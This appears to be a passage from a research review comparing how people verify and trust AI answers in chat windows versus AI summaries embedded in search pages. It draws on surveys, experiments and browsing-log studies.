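*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, tries to reconcile these findings. The studies included more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer humans. For example, they might welcome a stock forecast from an AI but want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate, because they feel their own case needs individual attention.

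Responsibility also affects how willing people are to rely on AI. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong preference for human advice in the second group. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes experienced workers who were more averse to algorithms because they felt accountable for the results of bad advice. In other experiments, feedback on an algorithm's performance reduced aversion. Some apparent aversion may also be reluctance to give up control, since participants in one experiment underused both human and AI agents that performed better than they did.

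The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. Experiments on aversion usually ask people to choose between advisers or decide how much weight to give an adviser, so they have to think about the source. In the cockpit experiments, people were busy, the advice was already in front of them, and following it was easier than checking it. Someone who says she would never take medical advice from an AI may still accept a claim in an AI summary without checking it as she scrolls to a link to a hospital's website.

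This difference suggests the hypothesis that a product that hides or barely labels its AI source could remove algorithm aversion while leaving the effort-saving part of automation bias in place. People can discount advice for coming from a machine only if they know that it does, but they can accept an answer to save effort without knowing who or what wrote it. In such a product, people would accept more of the AI's text, including more of its errors, even though the text was no better.

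Some evidence in Irlenbusch's survey fits the first half of this hypothesis. In one experiment, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human-made music when they didn't know its origin, but valued it much less once they knew AI had made it. However, judging music differs from checking facts, and in another experiment, people followed AI advice encouraging dishonesty to a similar extent whether or not they knew it came from AI.

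The hypothesis could also fail in the opposite direction, since hiding the label may make people who think highly of AI more careful. Many searches are for simple facts, and people may well prefer a machine for those. But a patient asking how often to have her blood tested wants a fact and advice that fits her case. She might take an unlabeled answer for a standard rule that Google had looked up, when an AI label might have reminded her that it doesn't take her medical history into account.

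## How often do people check answers in a chat window?

Embedding can lower scrutiny only if people already scrutinize answers in chat. If chat users check 60 of every 100 answers, an embedded product could cut that to 30 or fewer. If they check only five, there is little room for a drop, and a field study that finds little checking on a search page hasn't found a problem specific to search pages. Estimates of the rate in chat range from about one answer in ten to nearly two in three, depending on what the researchers counted.

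### Surveys, clicks and browser logs

People describe themselves as fairly careful. In a survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and 51.6% said the same of numbers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, respondents' average agreement that they often double-check AI answers was only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

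People click on sources much less often. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over a reference about 22% of the time and clicked one about 12% of the time, the highest rates for any system in the study. They were still highly satisfied with the answers.

Some of this gap may exist because people exaggerate in surveys. But click counts also miss anyone who checks an answer without using the chatbot's own links. The experiment in *The Decision to Verify* shows how many people do that. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each page opened with an answer from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and linked to its sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot,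 press a button that opened Google results without an AI summary, or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Participants opened at least one outside page for 62% to 64% of the answers, depending on the question. They visited ordinary web pages for about 55% of answers and other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summary, for about 20%. Only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited came from links the chatbot had supplied, so counting clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of the checking.

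The true rate in everyday chat is probably lower than 62%. The experiment put a search button under every answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned about the browser extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. The team also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it could also have removed people who rely completely on chatbots. However, the extension could not record pages that people opened in another browser, so it could have missed some checks.

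Checking also varies within chat. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* examined conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. When Claude produced an artifact (a finished item such as a document or an app), users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The data include only what people typed to Claude, so they leave out any searching in another tab. If people check less when a chatbot's output looks finished, the kind of text may explain part of the difference in checking between chat and a word processor, rather than the window the text appears in.

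### Habit more than suspicion

Few participants in *The Decision to Verify* checked answers at close to the average rate. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. If everyone had instead had an independent 55% chance of checking each answer, about six people would have checked all six (0.55⁶ ≈ 2.8%) and about two would have checked none (0.45⁶ ≈ 0.8%).

Participants were no more likely to open web pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened pages more often when they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot, and much less often if they trusted chatbots in general. The paper treats this trust as an existing attitude, but the team measured it after the task, so some participants may have distrusted chatbots because they had just checked one's answers and found mistakes.

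When researchers asked participants how they had decided what to believe, 115 said they checked only in certain cases, usually when an answer sounded wrong. But in the logs, only 54 people opened web pages for some questions and not others. People seem to remember weighing each answer when they were mostly following a habit.

Because of this split, the measured effect of embedding depends on who is in the study. People who never check chat answers can't check less when the AI is embedded in search, so any average drop must come from people who usually check. A study that recruits mainly non-checkers would find little or no difference between chat and search, even if embedding made the others check less.

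*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) found a similar range of habits among 22 people in Germany who thought aloud while answering four health questions. The screen showed a web search engine beside a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, and participants could use either or both. Some judged or compared sources in every task, while five never did.

Participants turned to the chat because it was easy. One went back to it because "reading everything seems too much", and eight switched to it from web search when the search results disappointed them. Participants rarely switched from chat to web search out of dissatisfaction, since the chatbot always produced something that answered the question. They mostly switched to verify what the chatbot had said. Those who used only the chat for a task had started out more confident in their own answer (3.5 on a seven-point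 scale) than those who used both tools (2.2). They may have wanted a quick confirmation.

In the 17 tasks that people completed with chat alone, only one person tried to verify an answer, by asking the chatbot which studies supported its claim. People judged whether a source was trustworthy in 16 of the 26 tasks they did with web search alone. The chatbot gave no sources, so its users had none to judge without leaving the chat. One participant noticed the lack of sources and said it bothered him a little, but that he would still trust the chatbot completely.

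### When checking doesn't help

In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot's mistakes reduced participants' accuracy more than they should have if people had effectively verified more than 60% of answers. The odds that a participant chose the correct option were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right. For a typical question, the paper's statistical model implies that participants were correct about 70% of the time after a correct chatbot answer and about 25% after a wrong one. The questions were deliberately hard, chosen because web sources on them conflict or mislead. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers.

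People who generally consulted more AI sources beyond the first chatbot were more accurate, and the paper recommends this as a strategy. The advice is less convincing because the same person did no better on questions where she consulted more of these sources than usual, which suggests that the higher accuracy reflected differences between people rather than a benefit of the extra sources. The advantage was also clear only when the first chatbot was right, so a second AI may have reassured doubters more than it exposed errors.

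Participants who knew more about terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were better at rejecting wrong answers, although they didn't open more pages. They therefore did some useful scrutiny mentally, which a browser extension can't record.

The chatbot's tone also affected how often people agreed with it. Half of the participants saw a warm version, which gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and ended by offering more help. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, yet people checked about as often, and only seven mentioned its tone. The paper treats this as an effect specific to wrong answers, but agreement with correct answers rose almost as much, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Search summaries usually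 lack this warmth, which is one advantage they have over a friendly chatbot.

Searching can also make people more confident without making them right. Mayerhofer and colleagues asked participants for a yes-or-no answer before and after each task, along with their confidence from 1 to 7, and marked the answers against systematic reviews of the medical evidence:

| Question and correct answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
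|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help low back pain? No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Participants' confidence rose just as sharply on the two questions where their accuracy fell. The treatment doesn't work in either case, so participants ended up mostly answering yes to every question. Web pages and chatbots may both tend to say that treatments help, in which case checking one against the other would confirm the mistake. Across all 88 tasks, verification had almost no correlation with answering correctly (0.03).

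Participants were right in 77% of tasks with web search alone and 76% with chat alone, so chat was not clearly the cause of their mistakes. They did worst when they used both (47%), but they tended to use both on the two questions that misled nearly everyone. Earlier research on ordinary search engines had also found that people become more confident after searching, whether or not they find the right answer. The study had 22 participants and used an old model without source links, so it is better evidence about why people check answers than about how often today's chat users do.

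### Accepting the first answer

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured overreliance with a shopping task that people could also solve by ordinary search. The researchers randomly assigned 90 people to a traditional search engine or an AI search tool that ran on GPT-3.5, and asked them five times which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. The first four comparisons were easy for the AI. The fifth involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the AI often gave the car's cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required the figure with the seats down.

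| | AI search | Traditional search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct on the fifth task | 47% | 93% |

On easy tasks, people who used the AI took half as long and were no less accurate. On the fifth task, all 27 people who received wrong information from the AI chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who received accurate information chose the right one. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about the same vehicle or measurement. The two groups also rated their results as equally reliable, so the AI users apparently did not notice that anything was wrong.

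Whether people are less accurate overall with the faster tool depends on how many comparisons resemble the fifth task. If that fraction is *e*, AI users will be right in 95.3 − 48.3*e* percent of cases and traditional searchers in 92.3 + 0.7*e* percent. AI users become less accurate than traditional searchers once *e* exceeds about 6%. This threshold is rough because the three-point difference on the easy tasks could be due to chance.

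The tool in this experiment was not quite a chatbot, since it treated each query separately, gave no links and couldn't hold a conversation. It had these limits partly because the researchers ran the study in the spring of 2023. In practice, participants could check an answer only by asking the tool again, which is harder than opening a page already on the screen. Getting four good answers before the bad one may also have made them less careful.

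People did check answers when they had a reason to. In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool, and the researchers tested marking in red the figures the model was least certain about. Accuracy on the difficult task was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked in green the figures the model was confident about. Many participants who saw the red marks asked a second question, while most people without a cue decided after one answer.

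### Effort that goes into asking

Chat might seem to call for more attention than glancing at a search page, because the user has to think of a question, type it and wait. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested where users put their effort. They asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a concert, play or sports game from about 4,000 real events in New York City. One in 20 participants would win either a ticket to their chosen event or money, which gave everyone a reason to choose well. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use menus with a simple search box, an AI chat, or a hybrid of menus and AI.

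Chat users searched for 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 2.8 minutes for people using menus. But writing queries and waiting for replies took up 36.8% of a chat session and only 2.6% of a menu session, so chat users spent less time looking at events (roughly 2.3 minutes compared with 2.7). They were also more likely to pick one of the first ten events they saw (62.8% compared with 49.0%), and were less satisfied with their choice.

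Allu and Kagan call this "prompting fatigue". Within the chat group, each extra minute spent composing prompts and waiting was associated with a ten-percentage-point higher chance of choosing from the top ten, while time spent inspecting results made no clear difference. Outcomes were much the same with GPT-4.1 mini as with the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Because people were randomly assigned to chat or menus, the experiment shows that chat changed how they divided their time, but not that tiredness made them pick from the top. The chat ranked events by how well they matched the query, while the menus listed them by date, so chat users had a better reason to stop early. Allu and Kagan acknowledge that some people may have stopped because nothing further down looked better. The loss was largest among people with no particular event in mind, who valued their choice about $16 less with chat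 than with menus. For them, a close match to a vague request such as "something fun this weekend" is a poor guide to which event they would enjoy most.

The experiment also had no wrong answers to catch, because the chat could recommend only events that existed and participants were choosing by taste. It therefore measured how closely people inspect results, not how well they detect errors. Even so, it undermines the assumption that people are careful in chat because they are actively involved. Writing a question takes effort, but people do it before there is an answer to scrutinize. The patient asking about her blood tests may spend a minute describing her medicine and symptoms to a chatbot, and then give its reply no more thought than she would give a summary she hadn't asked for.

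## Is the same text believed more in a search result than in a chat?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people believe the same AI answer more on a search page or in a chat window. Four experiments come close by showing identical text to different groups in different settings. In one, Americans were slightly more willing to share AI-written text when it looked like an ordinary search snippet and they believed no AI had written it. In two others, people were worse at telling accurate text from inaccurate text when it seemed to come from a chatbot than when it was on a static page. In the fourth, the setting made no difference. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things and didn't all include wrong answers.

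### The same answer with and without an AI label

Li and Aral collected their answers in January 2024 by entering nine queries into an early version of Google's AI Overviews. Five queries were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. That spring, each of the 4,927 participants saw all nine answers, one per page, and rated them on a seven-point scale.

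The researchers randomly divided participants into six groups, two of which show what happens when readers don't know that AI wrote a text. One group of 814 people saw the answers in Google's AI layout, without source links, and knew that AI had written them. Another 842 people saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet. The researchers falsely told this second group that generative AI had not created the answers, and debriefed them afterwards.

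The snippet group's trust ratings were 0.043 points higher on average, and its members were 0.141 points more willing to share the answers with a friend. Both differences are small. If one person in 23 rated every answer a full point higher, that alone would raise average trust by 0.043 points. For the sharing difference, it would take one person in seven.

The trust result is also fragile. The main analysis treats more than 44,000 ratings as separate pieces of evidence, although each participant gave nine, and someone who trusts one answer will probably trust the next. Li and Aral also ran a randomization test, which shuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone produced a difference at least as large as the real one. This happened in 27% of shuffles for trust and 2.4% for sharing. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that people were more willing to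 share the snippet, but only weak evidence that they trusted it more.

The snippet group also spent 2.5 seconds less on each page than the plain AI group and clicked 0.57 fewer times. These differences are weak evidence about whether hiding the AI source makes people less careful. Neither group had any source links to open, and the click count includes every click on the page, which also held six rating questions. The snippet group's behavior was also fairly ordinary, since two other groups, whose members knew they were reading AI text, spent about 1.5 seconds less per page than the plain AI group and clicked about 0.4 fewer times.

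Trust was also only weakly related to behavior. Among participants who saw AI-labeled answers, each extra point of trust was associated with 1.1 fewer seconds and 0.11 more clicks per page, and trust accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in either measure.

Even the sharing result has two possible explanations, because the label and the layout changed together. People may have preferred the snippet because they believed no AI was involved, or because they were used to seeing reliable answers in that kind of box. The researchers also explicitly said that AI had not written the text, whereas readers of an unlabeled summary in a real product have to guess. Because both groups saw a search-style answer, the experiment compares AI search with ordinary search, not with chat.

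Two of the nine answers contained mistakes made by Google's AI. The answer on inflation recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, which are ways to fight deflation. The answer on vaccines gave a narrower age range for a booster than its source did. Inflation was the only topic on which people trusted the AI-labeled answer significantly less than the snippet, and vaccines was one of three on which they were significantly less willing to share it. The AI label may have made people more alert to the mistakes. But the researchers did not design the experiment to test this, and with nine topics, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

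### References, highlighting and other additions

The other four groups in Li and Aral's experiment also knew they were reading AI text, but the researchers added something to each group's pages. The table compares every group with the one that saw plain AI answers. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

| Version shown | Trust | Willingness to share | Seconds per page | Clicks per page |
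|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet said not to be by AI | (+0.04) | +0.14 | −2.5 | −0.57 |
| AI answer with source links | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 | +0.33 |
| AI answer with uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 | −0.41 |
| AI answer with other users' feedback | (+0.02) | (+0.02) | (−1.7) | −0.43 |
| AI answer with an explanation of AI search | (−0.01) | (+0.01) | (−1.3) | −0.44 |

Source links raised trust whether or not they were valid. The researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no clear difference to people's ratings. People with links spent longer on the page, especially during the first three tasks, but even those whose first answer contained a bad link did not rate the answers significantly lower. This is worrying if links are meant to prompt checking, but the answer's text was unchanged, so a reader who found one dead link might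 reasonably have kept believing it.

Links increased trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. The same groups trusted plain AI answers less than others did, so links may have reassured the people who were most doubtful at first.

Uncertainty highlighting had the largest effect on trust. Orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, and green marked claims that a valid source supported. Some answers had both colors and others only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, using both colors left trust almost unchanged compared with no highlighting (−0.157 + 0.338/2 ≈ 0.01), while orange alone lowered it by about a third of a point. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is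 high or low, but no participant saw an answer with only green.

The lower trust may have been sensible, since the orange claims were disputed. But people also spent five seconds less on each highlighted page, which suggests they accepted the colors as a final judgment instead of a reason to investigate. In the car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, red marks led many people to ask the AI a second question. Participants here had no AI to question and no links to follow, so a lower rating was the easiest response.

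The feedback was a sentence stating what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The researchers drew this percentage at random, from 65% to 95% for positive feedback and from 5% to 35% for negative, so it had nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Trust was still 0.21 points lower after negative feedback than after positive, though the two effects largely canceled out in the group's average.

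The explanation described how Google's AI search works and listed its advantages and drawbacks. It had no effect overall but raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. This may be because the text, adapted from Google's description, states that checking answers against web results reduces errors.

Highlighting and negative feedback each changed trust several times more than presenting the text as a non-AI snippet did. Trust could therefore differ more between two AI summaries on the same search page than between an AI summary and a traditional snippet.

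### Mistakes in a chatbot's answer

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that measured how well people could tell accurate text from inaccurate text. A total of 1,222 people in the United Kingdom took part.

The team prepared short answers to general questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic. Each answer had an accurate version and one with two to four mistakes. Some mistakes were contradictions that a reader could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that it won't notice you. Every participant rated the credibility of accurate answers on half of the topics and inaccurate answers on the rest.

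One group watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing out the answers, another watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking them, and a third read them in screenshots of Wikipedia pages. The content was identical in all three.

In the first experiment, with 556 people, discernment was worst for Alexa. It was slightly worse for ChatGPT than for Wikipedia, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.21). In the second experiment, with 666 people, discernment was worse for both the typed chatbot (p = 0.03) and the voice assistant (p = 0.008) than for the encyclopedia. The evidence that discernment is worse with voice is therefore stronger than the evidence for typed chat, where the difference was significant in only one of the two experiments. The researchers dropped two of the original six topics from the second experiment because people responded to them oddly.

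The second experiment also tested whether brands explain the difference. Half of the participants saw or heard versions without ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia branding, and the results were nearly the same. This suggests that people weren't relying on their opinions of particular brands. But they could still tell a chatbot from an encyclopedia, so the experiment didn't remove the effect of knowing what kind of source they were using.

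People did not seem to make less effort with the chatbot. In the first experiment, they rated their mental effort at 85 out of 100 for ChatGPT, 86 for Wikipedia and 87 for Alexa. The differences in the second experiment were also too small to rule out chance. In each experiment, about 7% of participants admitted to checking facts online, with no clear difference between the formats. Conversation may therefore make scrutiny less effective without making people think they are scrutinizing less. However, the main results exclude the participants who admitted to checking, so the discernment scores describe only those who judged the answers from the text and their own knowledge.

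Anderl and colleagues suggest that a conversation encourages people to treat a machine somewhat like a person and to assume, as they usually would in conversation, that it is trying to tell the truth. In the first experiment, people's sense of interacting with an intelligent being averaged 3.7 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 2.5 for Wikipedia. Those who felt it more strongly also found the answers more credible. But the researchers didn't vary this feeling independently, so it may not be the cause. It also predicted how credible people found the answers in general, so it doesn't explain why the conversation made inaccurate answers in particular more credible.

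A simpler possibility is that a recording is harder to reread than a screenshot. Participants watching ChatGPT type had to follow its pace, whereas those shown a Wikipedia screenshot could linger over a suspicious sentence from the start. But participants could still reread text that had already been typed, and they found it about as easy to process as the Wikipedia text, so pace may not explain much of the difference.

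### Health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

The typing recording doesn't seem to fully explain the difference between chat and static text, because the difference remained in an experiment that used still images of the chat. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) gave 405 people in Poland four short health texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post.

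According to a fact-checking service, two of the claims were true: soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever, and vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. Of the other two, one promoted drinking urine as a treatment and the other said that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
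|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format did not significantly affect how people rated the true claims. But they rated the false claims about 0.4 points more credible in a ChatGPT conversation, and about 0.7 points more credible on a forum, than in an article. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was therefore about half as large in the chat as in the article. Across all four texts, the forum had the highest average rating, although its lead over ChatGPT could have been due to chance.

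The forum result suggests that people's discernment can fall even when they don't believe they are reading AI text. Both the chat and the forum present information as one party talking to another, which may make readers less critical. But the forum screenshots included voting buttons and a username that implied health expertise, so readers may have thought a doctor was answering. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, which the chat lacked. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero acknowledge that their results apply to these formats as a whole and can't isolate the effect of conversation.

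People who used AI more often were no better or worse at judging the ChatGPT texts. Most participants were women, many were students, and the experiment included only two false claims. The true and false claims also concerned different subjects, so the size of each gap partly reflects how strange urine therapy sounds. All three groups read the same claims, so this doesn't affect the comparison between formats.

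The researchers also excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly identify the format afterwards. That makes sense for testing the effect of a format people have noticed, but it means the experiment can't show how people judge false claims when they don't notice what kind of text they are reading. Such readers are an important group in everyday use of embedded AI.

### When all the text is accurate

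*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of the interface. Its 606 English-speaking participants read four texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. One group saw the texts in images of ChatGPT, another in images of Wikipedia, and a third as plain text. Each participant read two texts from Wikipedia and two that ChatGPT had written.

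Participants answered comprehension questions and then rated how well 11 adjectives, such as "accurate," "honest" and "confusing," described each text. The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three interfaces. Competence, clarity, reading time and mistakes on the comprehension questions did not differ significantly between the interfaces either.

Who wrote the text did matter. People found the ChatGPT texts clearer and more engaging than the Wikipedia ones and read them about 5% faster, but found both equally competent and trustworthy. A smooth style can therefore make AI text easier to read wherever it appears, including on a search page.

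The experiment can't show whether the interface affects how well people tell accurate text from inaccurate text, because the researchers had checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major mistakes. For the same reason, it gives only limited support to the paper's conclusion that users don't judge text critically.

The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | What varied around the text | What researchers measured | What they found |
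|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | AI search layout with an AI label, or snippet layout with a denial that AI wrote it | Trust, willingness to share, time and clicks | Slightly more willingness to share the snippet, uncertain difference in trust |
| Anderl and colleagues | Typed chatbot, voice assistant or encyclopedia, with and without brands | Credibility of accurate and inaccurate answers | Worse discernment with voice, and with typed chat in the second experiment |
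| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Article, ChatGPT conversation or forum | Credibility of true and false health claims | False claims more credible in the chat and on the forum |
| Huschens and colleagues | ChatGPT, Wikipedia or plain text | Credibility, comprehension and reading time | No difference between interfaces |

### Reconciling the results

Most of the disagreement goes away if we consider accurate and inaccurate text separately. Format made no difference to how people judged the true health claims in the Polish experiment or the accurate texts used by Huschens and colleagues. Most of Li and Aral's answers had no known mistakes, and trust in them barely differed between the AI and snippet versions. The larger differences appeared when people read false text in a conversation.

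There is a plausible reason for this pattern. Suppose a reader gives a text the rating *R* unless she notices a mistake, in which case she lowers it by *d*. If she notices mistakes with probability *n*, her average rating is:

- *R* for accurate text
- *R* − *nd* for inaccurate text

The gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate text is *nd*, the number of mistakes people notice times the amount each one lowers the rating. If conversation makes people notice fewer mistakes, *n* falls, so inaccurate text gains credibility while accurate text stays the same. The gap halved in the Polish experiment, which would mean that people noticed about half as many mistakes in the chat as in the article if the whole gap came from noticing mistakes and each one lowered the rating equally. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. People may also have noticed just as many mistakes in the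 chat but penalized them less.

Anderl and colleagues instead attribute the null result to Huschens and colleagues' use of still images of ChatGPT, which they argue made its conversational nature less noticeable. That may have weakened the effect. But the Polish experiment also used still images and did find a difference for false claims, so the lack of mistakes is the better explanation.

A related question is whether hiding an AI source raises trust. People often prefer a human source when asked about sources in general. In Hoem and Ervik's *A new future of information retrieval?* (2025), survey participants considered Google more functional and reliable than ChatGPT, but equally helpful. Participants in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* rated a human nurse as more competent and benevolent than an AI nurse. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, participants rated encyclopedias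 as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they were worse at rejecting specific inaccurate answers from the sources they trusted less.

General distrust of AI therefore seems to have little influence on how people judge a particular text. The label may still have a small effect, as Li and Aral's sharing result suggests. Huschens and colleagues found no effect, but their groups of about 200 people were too small to reliably detect one that slight.

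An AI label can also matter within a conversation. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots changed people's minds even though people perceived them as AI. Participants seemed to consider the chatbot labeled as AI less neutral than one posing as a person. But the researchers had excluded people who realized that the supposed person was a chatbot, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually gullible. If the effect is real, hiding the source could raise trust in chat as well as in embedded text.

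These findings suggest that people might believe an unlabeled embedded summary slightly more than a labeled one, but still notice its mistakes more often than they would in a chat. The patient who reads in an unlabeled box on Google that she needs a blood test every two weeks might accept the advice a little more readily than if it were labeled as AI, and be more likely than in a chat to notice if the next sentence contradicts it.

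In the available figures, moving text into a chat seems to have a larger effect than presenting it as a non-AI snippet. False health claims gained credibility by about 10% of the full rating scale when they were moved from an article to a chat. Presenting AI text as a non-AI snippet raised willingness to share it by about 2% of the scale and trust by less than 1%. These percentages come from different countries, texts and questions, so they give only a rough idea of which effect matters more. Still, they are some evidence against the view that people examine text more carefully in a chat than on a search page.

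The weakest part of this reconciliation is the assumption that an AI summary on a search page works like other static text. The static pages on which people judged best looked like Wikipedia entries and an online article. An AI Overview doesn't appear word by word as a chatbot's reply does, but like a chatbot it answers the reader's question directly in a few fluent sentences. It probably shares the articles' advantage if people judge articles better because nobody appears to be talking to them, but it may not if the reason is that the article format prompts them to read critically.

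### The comparison still missing

Participants in all four experiments judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. Those in the studies by Anderl and colleagues, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, and Huschens and colleagues only looked at images or recordings, so they didn't type a question, wait for a reply or challenge it. Having to rate the text probably also made participants read it more carefully than usual.

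Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger when people use a chatbot themselves, because it will feel more like dealing with a person. The opposite is also possible, since a user can ask the chatbot to explain a contradiction. Persuasion research doesn't settle this. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compares seven tests of single AI messages with five of conversations and finds no significant difference in how persuasive they were relative to humans. So few tests could have missed a moderate difference, and persuading someone of an opinion isn't the same as getting them to accept a factual mistake.

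In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 participants each looked for health information using a text chat, a smart speaker and a talking robot, all running on GPT-4, and could ask their own follow-up questions. They trusted information from the text chat more than information from the robot, while the speaker did not differ significantly from either. Several said they liked being able to look back at text and compare parts of it. However, the model could give a different answer each time, so the information may not have been the same across interfaces. All three interfaces were also conversational, so the experiment doesn't show how any of them compares with a search page.

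Newer work on embedded AI also doesn't compare the same text in a search result and in a chat. In *Users' Trust Perceptions of AI Search Results*, Cordoves (2025) showed people screenshots of AI Overviews and of traditional search links, and found that their confidence in each depended on the subject of the search. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) describes an experiment on an AI assistant embedded in a Reddit page about Covid vaccines. All four groups saw the same post and comments, but every version was on Reddit, so the experiment had no separate chat for comparison.

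*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) tested a chat interface against a dashboard. Participants generally found the chat more useful, but they leaned towards the dashboard when asked which they would use if confidence mattered. Many were wary of the chat because its answers were easy to get but hard to inspect. This somewhat supports the idea that people can be cautious in chat, although a dashboard displays data directly rather than embedding an AI-written answer.

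To separate the effect of the label from that of the setting, an experiment would need at least four groups: search and chat, each with and without a clear AI label. The most useful comparison would be between the two labeled groups, because both would know they were reading AI text. If the labeled search group caught more of the planted errors, embedding would seem to help people judge the text. If both groups missed equally many, static text probably had an advantage in the earlier experiments because it looked like an article or an encyclopedia, which an AI summary doesn't.

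## What do people do when an AI summary appears in their own searches?

People visit fewer websites when an AI Overview answers their search. In the best study of browsing records, AI Overviews cut visits to other websites by more than a third on the searches where they appeared. These records cover people's own searches, whereas participants in the interface experiments judged answers to questions that researchers chose. It is harder to tell whether AI Overviews also reduce scrutiny, because people open web pages for many reasons besides checking an answer.

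### Browsing records from 900 Americans

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 American adults who let an app track them during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

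These figures don't show that the overviews caused the difference, because Google shows overviews for particular kinds of search. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one. Someone who asks when a film came out may not need to open another page, whether or not an AI writes the answer.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data with a statistical model that adjusts for the wording of each search and each person's general tendency to click. For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared. The association was weaker for longer searches. People's tendency to click also varied widely, and someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking (e^1.614 ≈ 5).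 This resembles the split among chat users, most of whom either always checked or never did. But the model can't adjust for what a person wanted to know, and Chapekis and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims.

Pew's researchers also relied on searches they reran in April, not the pages people had originally seen. They checked whether the next address each person had visited was among the links. If a link had dropped out of the results by then, Pew would have counted a real click on it as leaving for an unrelated site. This may partly explain why the click rates are so low. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google dismissed the study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset."

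### Hiding the summaries at random

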